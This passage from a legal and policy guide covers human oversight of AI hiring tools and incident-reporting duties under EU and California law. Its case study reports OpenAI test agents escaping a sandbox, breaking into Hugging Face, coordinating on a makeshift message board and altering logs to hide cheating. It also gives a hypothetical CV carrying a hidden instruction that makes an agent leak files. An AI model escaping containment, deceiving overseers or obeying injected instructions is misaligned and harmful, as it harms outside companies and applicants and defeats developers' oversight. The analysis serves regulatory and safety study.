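The state's separate rules on employment discrimination, which contain the four-year retention period, also cover software that merely helps a person decide. New York City's law on hiring tools falls in between, requiring an annual bias audit when an employer relies solely on a tool's score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion.

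The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 through rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which took effect in February 2026. Companies may now make solely automated decisions on most lawful bases, including legitimate interests, if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain for sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify in regulations what that phrase covers.

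The European Commission proposed a smaller step in the same direction in its Digital Omnibus bill. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text in the Council appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until Parliament and the Council agree to change it.

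| Rule | Does adding a genuine reviewer take a hiring tool outside it? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Yes |
| California's privacy regulations | Yes, if the reviewer meets the three conditions |
| New York City's audit law | Only if the score no longer dominates the decision |
| California's employment discrimination rules | No |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | No, at least for a tool that ranks applicants |

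### Why a nominal reviewer is tempting

Once a company has a reviewer, Article 22 no longer applies to its decisions, and applicants lose the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. A careful reviewer gives them better protection than those rights would, but one who clicks "confirm" 900 times a day gives them none. In that case, an openly automated system with a good appeals process could easily treat them better.

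Careless human review does not satisfy the law. In guidelines from 2018, before *SCHUFA*, EU regulators warned that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. But a rejected applicant sees the same e-mail whether the review was careful or careless. Regulators rarely examine a company's review process unless someone complains, and people seldom complain because they cannot see the process.

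Some hiring systems have this problem by design. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes a typical sequence: software extracts data from CVs, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist, and recruiters make the final decision. The recruiters provide human oversight for the applicants on the shortlist. If nobody reviews the others, software alone has rejected them, even though the company can truthfully say that a human makes every hiring decision.

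The AI Act weakens the incentive because its oversight duties apply with or without a reviewer. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a significant decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a human made the decision. That right depends on the Act's high-risk classification, so it probably has no effect on hiring before December 2027.

### Whether overseers catch errors

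The most directly relevant experiment comes from the Commission's own research centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023, half from human resources and half from banking. Each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done a timed adding task as a stand-in for work and decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had performed well.

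About a third of them decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no detectable difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

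Yet even when the AI rated one applicant much higher than the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers call this reluctance algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. So participants ignored a lot of useful advice but were still influenced by the AI's bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that summarised the study for policymakers, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

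Choosing who is better at sums is very different from choosing a nurse, and nobody trained these overseers or held them responsible for the result. I still give the finding about the warning a lot of weight, because Article 14 relies on much the same remedy.

Two other experiments found that people followed the AI more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs with simulated AI advice. Without AI, or with unbiased advice, participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one racial group, participants picked that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters 44 CVs each and varied the quality of the AI assisting them. Because they made less effort, recruiters with the better AI assessed applicants less accurately than those with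 the worse one, so oversight may weaken as a vendor improves its product.

Human oversight is a widespread legal duty, but evidence about it is still limited. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies compare the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions.

### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent makes case-by-case approval even harder. Suppose the hiring assistant became an agent that took 40 actions per application, such as opening files, writing to applicants and updating the database. Approving all 400,000 actions a month at ten seconds each would take 1,111 hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in more than 40%, but they also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving steps to watching and intervening,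 which may be sensible for code they can test and undo.

The firm should require human approval for actions that cannot be undone, such as sending a rejection e-mail, and let the agent do the rest. A "stop" button must also be designed with partly finished work in mind, because an agent halted halfway through a batch may have rejected 300 applicants and left 200 with no answer. If the software holds outgoing messages in a queue for a day, stopping it leaves all the applicants in the same position.

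### Is the legal assumption sound?

Oversight duties assume that a person who can correct a machine will do so. After examining 41 policies on government algorithms, Green argued in 2022 that people cannot reliably provide this oversight and that requiring it lends legitimacy to flawed systems. He proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before relying on it.

Defenders of the duties have good replies. Most experiments test people without the training, authority and support that Article 26(2) requires, so they show the effects of bad oversight. A person can also take into account circumstances missing from the software's input, and HIIG, a Berlin research institute, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous lending cases. Applicants also benefit somewhat from having an identifiable person answer for a decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

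These replies justify keeping the duties but do not show that any particular arrangement works. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring outcomes and reviewing overrides for bias instead of relying on individual overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are cheap but may reveal little about effectiveness, with experiments on the actual overseers, which are costly and depend on the context. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, so a regulator would have good grounds to ask for test results.

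### What reviewers need to see

A reviewer who sees only "score 41" cannot judge whether the score is wrong. The GDPR permits reviewers to see the CV to check the score, since the firm needs it to decide on the application, but it does not justify showing every reviewer everything. The firm could hide names, photographs and dates of birth at first and reveal them only when a question depends on them. Someone investigating a discrimination complaint needs more, including other applicants' files for comparison, so the firm should give that task to only a few people.

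Explanations can also expose trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' rights. National law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

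This solution protects the vendor's formula fairly well, but it is slow, and the vendor may not have the information. Punzi and colleagues point out that a vendor building on another company's model may lack the technical details it needs, which makes oversight harder for the deployer. Asking the model to explain its score is not a reliable substitute, because a language model can give a plausible reason that played no part in the result. The firm can get better evidence by rerunning the CV with one detail changed, several times if the output varies. If adding a forklift licence raises the score from about 41 to about 70, the recruiter and the applicant both learn something they can check.

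### Reviewing 10,000 applications a month

Reviewing all 10,000 applications at five minutes each takes about 833 hours a month, which requires six recruiters with 140 hours each. The comparison below uses invented but plausible figures. The assistant recommends rejecting 9,000 applicants, and 450 of those recommendations are wrong. Its software flags 800 of the rejections as doubtful, including 180 of the wrong ones. A recruiter who spends five minutes on a file notices 60% of the errors, and one who spends 30 seconds notices 5%.

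| Design | Hours a month | Wrongful rejections caught | Status of rejections under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every application | 833 | 270 | Outside it, if the review is genuine |
| Review every rejection | 750 | 270 | Outside it, if the review is genuine |
| Review flagged rejections and 400 random others | 100 | About 116 | 7,800 are solely automated |
| Glance at every rejection for 30 seconds | 75 | About 23 | Outside it on paper, probably not in law |

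Reviewing only the rejections loses little, because recruiters will meet the other applicants at interview. The sample design catches more than three times as many errors per hour as a full review. It can also reveal patterns, so if six of eight errors found in the 400 random files involve foreign diplomas, the firm can have the fault fixed and rerun every affected application. Eight errors are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, though, and the true rate of noticeable errors could be from about 1% to 4%.

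The sample design might well satisfy Article 14, which concerns oversight of the system, but it leaves 7,800 people with a solely automated rejection. For the Germans among them, the firm would need an exception to Article 22. Under the 2018 guidelines, automated shortlisting may be necessary for a contract when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for a post. The firm's case is weaker because it receives 10,000 a month across all its posts. The contract exception also does not cover decisions based on sensitive data, which CVs contain.

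The firm should therefore review every German rejection properly and use the sample design in California, where it must also give notices and explanations. If 4,000 of the 9,000 rejections are German, reviewing them takes 333 hours, and reviewing a proportionate sample of the Californian ones takes about 56 more. This is expensive, and a firm that can't afford it should use the assistant for less.

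### Signs that oversight has become a formality

Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, sort oversight failures into five types: missing measures, a poor interface, no workable override, no alerts, and overseers who lack information. In their set of nine AI systems, gaps were densest in human oversight, though one system had all five types. Most of these failures are visible before launch. Others develop later, as reviewers get used to the system, and the firm can look for them in its logs and working practices:

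- Reviewers almost never override the assistant, while complaints or blind reviews keep finding errors.
- The typical decision takes less time than reading a CV.
- Many rejections carry the same reason, word for word.
- Accepting a score takes one click, but overriding it requires a written justification or a manager's approval.
- Managers set targets for files per hour and none for accuracy.
- Reviewers cannot name a mistake that the assistant tends to make.
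- Nobody has ever tested the procedure for stopping the system.

A low override rate proves little by itself, because the assistant may be right. The firm needs a baseline to compare it with. If recruiters who can't see the assistant's scores disagree with 5% of its rejections, and recruiters who can see the scores override only 0.2%, the second group is probably deferring to the assistant.

Planted errors give a more direct measure. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. The firm could add 50 invented applications with deliberately wrong scores each month and count how many its recruiters correct. Reviewing them would take about four hours. The firm would have to keep the invented applicants out of its statistics and agree with the works council on how to use the results. If recruiters correct only five of the 50,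 more reviewing of the same kind will not help, and the firm should change the display, the workload or the training before it relies on their approval again.

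## Reporting incidents to authorities

A firm that finds its AI hiring assistant has been marking down older applicants can correct the scores, but it may also have to tell an authority, often before anyone knows the full cause. AI laws mostly place this duty on the company that made the system or model. Data protection and cybersecurity laws place it on the organisation that suffered a breach or whose product had the flaw. A single event can therefore require several companies to report different facts to different authorities.

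### Who must report, and how fast

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the member state where it happened. It must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. Shorter deadlines apply to deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and "widespread infringements", which are roughly breaches of EU law that harm people in several member states. For the hiring assistant, the duty starts on 2 December 2027.

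A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority. Article 73 focuses mainly on providers, as DLA Piper (2025) explains, but the provider's 15-day reporting deadline can run from the day the deployer became aware of the incident. If the hiring firm discovers discrimination on 1 March and tells the vendor on 13 March, the vendor may have only three days left to report it. Their contract should require the firm to tell the vendor about serious incidents within a day.

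The European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidelines on Article 73 that reports should let authorities take corrective measures in time. Under Article 73, makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, because device law already requires them to report injuries.

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55(1)(c). They must track and document serious incidents and report the relevant facts "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Code of Practice for these models, which companies can sign voluntarily to help demonstrate compliance, sets reporting deadlines in days.

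California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations) to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the Act's reporting deadline as 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

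The same event can also trigger reporting duties under four EU laws that are not specific to AI. The GDPR covers personal data breaches. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers significant incidents at organisations in listed sectors, such as hospitals and cloud companies. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products containing software, and its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers major technology incidents at banks and other financial firms.

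| Law | Who reports to whom | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to the market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Complete report if the first was incomplete |
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to the AI Office | Without undue delay | No fixed date |
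| Code of Practice | Signatory to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer to Cal OES | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional |
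| RAISE Act | Frontier developer to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No fixed date |
| GDPR | Controller to the data protection authority | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Missing details in phases |
| NIS2 | Covered organisation to the national cybersecurity response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 | Final report one month after the notification |
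| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer to the national response team and the EU cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 | 14 days after a fix is available for an exploited flaw; one month after the notification for a severe incident |
| DORA | Financial firm to its supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | 72 hours after the first report; final report a month later |

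Most of these periods start when the company discovers or becomes aware of the incident, and that moment can be hard to date. If a breach is likely to put people at high risk, the GDPR also requires the controller to tell them without undue delay. The Commission's Digital Omnibus bill would extend the GDPR's deadline for notifying authorities to 96 hours, limit that duty to high-risk breaches and create a single portal for reports under several EU laws.

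### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities and had confined them to a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet access.

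The agents escaped through Artifactory, a program that supplied their software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in using exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board the agents had improvised, and 700 joined the attack.

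The technical report dates the main events as follows:

- *26 May.* Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around this time, an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access.
- *27 June.* A monitoring tool flags agents scanning the internal network. On-call staff connect the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop.
- *5 July.* Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of Artifactory. They take it offline and preserve its storage. Cyber tests resume on 7 July.
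- *8 July.* Agents reach the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they compromise parts of Hugging Face.
- *16 July.* Hugging Face discloses the break-in.
- *19 July.* Another alert reaches OpenAI's staff, who see no connection to Hugging Face.
- *20 July.* OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, contacts the company and makes the connection.
- *21 July.* OpenAI discloses its role publicly.

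Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It told law enforcement and other authorities about the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It is much less clear which of those reports the law required.

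### Why California saw no duty to report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The statute, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Critical safety incident | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
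| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No reported harm came close |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

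(Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model.)

Snow's conclusion clearly holds for everything except deception. OpenAI found that models in these tests sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating. The deception category excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which KQED took to cover the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not the falsifying of a model's own records to mislead its developer.

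Whether the incident had to be reported would still have depended on whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's own report describes the agents' abilities as a critical shift in the security landscape, which supports finding that it did. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and the damage was limited. Cal OES's answer was defensible, though a cautious developer could reasonably have filed a report.

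New York's shorter deadline would not have changed the result, since its law uses the same definition. Both laws also apply only to frontier models. The legal research institute LawAI notes that there is not enough public information to tell whether the internal model that did most of the hacking used enough computing power to qualify.

Even when an incident qualifies, California receives little information. The report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may send an amended report but does not have to.

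### Why the AI Act's answer is uncertain

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Any duty to report would have come from Article 55(1)(c), which relies on the Act's general definition of a serious incident. Article 73 did not apply because it covers high-risk systems, and an internal hacking test is not one.

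Legislators wrote that definition for AI systems before they added the rules on general-purpose models. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public evidence pointed to a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The remaining category is "serious harm to property or the environment", but property here appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. SB 53 defines property to include intangible property but sets the threshold at a billion dollars, so the same theft of code could fall outside both laws.

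The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models offer a way around the definition, because paragraph 103 treats serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. One of its examples is "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters, meaning that someone copies the weights out of a secure environment or the model does so itself. LawAI argues that the word "self" implies a model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice supports this reading, since it requires a report when a model's involvement led directly or indirectly to a serious cybersecurity breach.

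This is probably the better reading, because regulators have at least as much reason to know when a model breaks into another company as when someone breaks into the model. But neither document binds a court. A provider could argue that a breach "related to the model" means a failure of the model's own security, and that the Commission can't use guidelines to extend a statutory definition. OpenAI signed the Code, so it would have had a harder time making that argument than a non-signatory.

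### Models that nobody has released

Much of the activity in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and ties the duty to report serious incidents, in Article 55(1)(c), to market access. On that reading, the duty might not cover a developer's most dangerous model if the developer keeps it internal because it considers the model too dangerous to sell.

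The Act is not entirely consistent on this point. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is put on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper note that another provision defines putting a system into service to include the provider's "own use", which could cover a company that has moved from testing an internal system to relying on it for work. That argument would have been weak for ExploitGym, which was plainly a test.

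A stronger argument is that the incident also involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, before the agents compromised Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a useful report then had to cover the internal model too. This makes sense, but the duty to report would then depend on which models happened to be involved. If the internal model had acted alone, the duty would have been much more doubtful, even though the damage could have been the same.

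Under such uncertainty, incidents can go unreported. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, the public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages. Some of them attempted to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this incident to the AI Office.

Neither case involved physical damage, so both depend on the Commission's broader reading. At Hugging Face, the agents penetrated production systems, and a model already on the market took part. At RubyGems, they abused a public service and attempted theft, so it is easier to argue that the breach was not "serious". The duty to report would be weaker still if only unreleased models were involved. These differences may explain why OpenAI reported one incident and not the other, but the attempted theft of other people's credentials would still matter to a regulator.

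In another case, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages, producing about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has since filed a report, but the Commission would not say when. The incident caused no demonstrated damage, so the filing does not prove that the law required a report.

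### What the general security laws would add

Hugging Face, as the victim, had different duties from OpenAI. If the agents obtained personal data for which Hugging Face was the controller, such as identifiable users' credentials, it had to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours under the GDPR, unless the breach was unlikely to put those users at risk. If its hosting business counts as a cloud service under NIS2, it also had to give an early warning of any significant incident within 24 hours. Neither law required it to identify the attacker before reporting.

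OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in JFrog's Artifactory in June and July, before the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began. If the same thing happened today, JFrog might have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation. However, the duty applies only if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. OpenAI owned the affected system and had started the test, and it is unclear whether an AI agent that nobody told to attack Artifactory is a malicious actor. A manufacturer should report anyway, because an attacker may know about the same flaw.

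These laws can therefore alert authorities to an incident even when the AI laws do not apply. But a data protection authority will mainly ask whose data leaked, and a cybersecurity team will mainly ask which flaw to patch. They may not learn that the attacker was an AI model evading its developer's controls.

### Newsom's order and the proposed changes

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. It directed a state agency to recommend changes to the law, including an updated definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order also revived the idea of a shutdown switch, which Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

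The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom said on 1 December that lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue another order the following week. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting" (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026). None of these proposals has yet changed SB 53's requirements.

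LawAI proposes requiring developers to report certain events whether or not anyone is hurt, including a model circumventing its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and theft of unreleased weights. A developer can check whether these events happened without estimating catastrophic risk. LawAI would also apply the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training, because smaller models are becoming more capable.

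OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing, but with a narrower trigger. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the extension would cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face attack and probably RubyGems. It would probably miss the takeover of the dormant wiki, which may not have held anything confidential. It would probably also miss the agents' earlier takeover of Artifactory, the clearest warning of what followed, because that happened inside OpenAI's own network.

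A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of such events, while AI has no comparable, widely adopted system. LawAI wants developers to report near misses and any other incident they consider important to public safety.

The dates above show why both the trigger for reporting and the deadline matter. Suppose OpenAI had been required to report any circumvention of its controls, and the reporting period had started on 5 July, when responders confirmed the takeover of Artifactory. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. If the period had started with the forbidden internet access on 26 May, even a 15-day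 deadline would have expired on 10 June.

*Follow-up investigation.* An early report could have prevented harm only if someone had acted on it. LawAI therefore proposes letting Cal OES compel records and testimony, direct the developer to investigate particular questions, and bring in outside experts to examine the developer's systems. It also proposes letting the state send confidential alerts to other developers whose systems have the same weakness. Existing law allows Cal OES to share reports with state and federal authorities, but not with those developers. The public gets only an annual summary, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

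### The case against reporting more

A broad reporting duty could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. A Cal OES spokesperson defended the current threshold to Mission Local, saying SB 53 was not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. The concern is reasonable, because models often find unintended ways to complete a task. OpenAI says that most of the cheating it found involved looking up answers on public websites or in version histories. If a developer ran two million tests a month and a model broke a minor restriction in one of every 10,000, the developer would have to file 200 reports a month. At two hours per report, the state would need about three full-time officials for that developer alone.

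Separate channels for serious and minor incidents would solve much of this problem. A developer could report within 72 hours when a model leaves its permitted environment, touches another organisation's systems or obtains credentials it should not have. It could count minor cases in a quarterly summary, so that officials would see a rising trend without reading every example.

Another concern is that stricter rules would burden smaller companies more. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an executive who argues that OpenAI can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than its competitors can. This objection is stronger against OpenAI's proposed monitoring and security requirements than against reporting. A short report costs very little compared with training a frontier model, although reliable detection can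 be expensive.

Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. The Commission states that a report on a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing, but an authority can still investigate the facts in the report. LawAI suggests a safe harbour like the one in aviation, where people who report can be protected from sanctions. Such protection should not cover harm the company caused recklessly, or companies could escape liability for that harm by reporting it quickly.

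### When not looking pays

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it, so a developer with poor monitoring has less to report. The law also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. LawAI points out that a company can reduce what the state learns by assessing that risk less thoroughly.

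Incidents can go unreported even when nobody acts in bad faith. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, found the agents on the German wiki. Some people in a company may also know about a problem without that knowledge reaching anyone who can act on it. OpenAI's internal team noticed forbidden internet access in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board.

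Some rules counter the incentive to avoid learning about incidents. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers to track serious incidents as well as report them, and Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data after sale. The GDPR and NIS2 require appropriate security measures, so a company that never looks for breaches may violate them even if it meets every reporting deadline. New York's 72-hour reporting period can start when a developer has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay reporting by putting off a final conclusion.

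California has weaker measures for bringing incidents to light. Large developers must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and follow those procedures. SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers, and members of the public can submit reports through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. LawAI's proposal to require developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures would add the most, because employees and outsiders can report only what they happen to see.

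### Building a reporting process

Monitoring should cover events that an engineer can recognise without legal advice. For an AI agent, these include contact with an unapproved address, use of credentials nobody gave it, changes to its own permissions and deleted log entries. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts burden the people who check them, so the software should group related alerts. The software should also accept complaints from applicants and outside researchers, since some harms never appear in system logs.

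Staff then need a severity scale that does not depend on why the system was running. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders correctly connected the scanning to a hacking test and advised against stopping it. A test explains why an agent is hacking, but not why it is hacking the company's own network. One simple rule would be to rate any action outside the permitted environment at the highest severity, even during a test, until someone shows it was harmless.

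Responders must preserve evidence before repairs destroy it. They should copy the logs, the agent's instructions and permissions, the model version and the affected storage, and record when they did so. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters a high-risk system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Preserving evidence should not delay containment, because the vendor can block an agent's network access immediately and still keep the system's state for investigators.

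One named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, should decide whether to stop the system and whether to report. That person should not manage the product or test that would have to stop. They also need a dated record of who knew what, because a reporting deadline may depend on who learned a particular fact and when.

The company can fill in much of each report in advance, including its contact details, the system's purpose, the likely authorities and the affected countries. The draft Article 73 guidelines include a template, and the Commission published another for general-purpose models in November 2025. During an incident, staff should mark each statement as confirmed, suspected or unknown, and describe the corrective measures carefully. Asked about the wiki report, a Commission spokesperson told reporters that such reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about planned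 measures.

### One leak, hour by hour

Suppose it is March 2028 and the hiring assistant has become an agent that can send e-mail. One applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to forward other applicants' files to an outside address, and the agent follows it. The vendor hosts the assistant and is large enough to fall under NIS2 as a cloud company. All the applicants applied through the German office.

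| Time | What people know | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 March, 09:00 | An alert reports e-mails to an unknown address | The vendor blocks outgoing mail and copies the logs |
| Monday, 11:00 | The agent sent 300 files; engineers believe they belong to invented applicants used for testing | The vendor records this as unconfirmed and starts the NIS2 clock |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | The cause is still unclear | The vendor sends its NIS2 early warning, one hour before the deadline |
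| Tuesday, 15:00 | Application numbers show that 260 of the files belong to real people | The vendor prepares to notify the firm |
| Tuesday, 16:00 | The firm learns of the leak | The firm's 72 hours under the GDPR begin |
| Thursday, 10:00 | The vendor has found the hidden instruction | The vendor sends its NIS2 notification, due by 11:00 |
| Thursday, 15:00 | Some files contain health information | The firm notifies the data protection authority and prepares to tell the applicants |
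| Tuesday 21 March | The full cause may still be uncertain | Last day for the vendor's AI Act report, counting from 6 March |

On Monday, the engineers mistakenly believed that the applicants were invented and so had no data protection rights. If the vendor had closed the case on that basis, it would have missed its NIS2 deadline, and the firm would not have learned of the breach in time to protect anyone. The vendor cautiously counted its NIS2 deadline from Monday because an outsider had made the agent send files, a failure that could cause serious damage even if these particular files were harmless.

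The firm's GDPR deadline is 16:00 on Friday, because regulators' guidance generally treats a controller as aware of a breach once its processor has informed it. The vendor must inform the firm without undue delay, and a regulator could ask why the vendor waited until Tuesday to compare application numbers. The vendor should have told the firm on Monday that the files might be real. The firm could then have checked them against its own list of invented applicants in a few minutes.

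It is less certain whether the leak is a serious incident under the AI Act. The leak may have breached data protection duties, which protect a fundamental right, but it is unclear how serious a breach must be to count. The vendor could send a short initial report explaining that doubt. It should also tell the model company about the hidden instruction, since the company's other customers may be vulnerable. On these facts, SB 53 would not require the model company to report anything. If the customer were a bank, DORA could require a first report within four hours of the bank classifying the leak as major.

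Early reports can also be wrong in the other direction. If the vendor had first estimated 10,000 leaked files, it would have to correct the number quickly and explain its original estimate. The EU rules allow for incomplete first reports, but the AI Office can fine providers of general-purpose models for supplying incomplete or misleading information in response to its requests. OpenAI (2026) first described the internal model in the Hugging Face attack as "pre-release", then clarified a week later that it had never intended to release the model. This matters under the AI Act because it affects whether the model was ever intended for the market. A reporting form should therefore have a separate field for each model's release status, and someone should check that field before the company sends the report.

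## Telling police or emergency services about a user

When misuse monitoring finds a user who may hurt someone, the provider has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company, often within hours and based on a few messages. The law may require, allow or forbid a report, depending on the kind of danger and who would receive the information.

### Child abuse material

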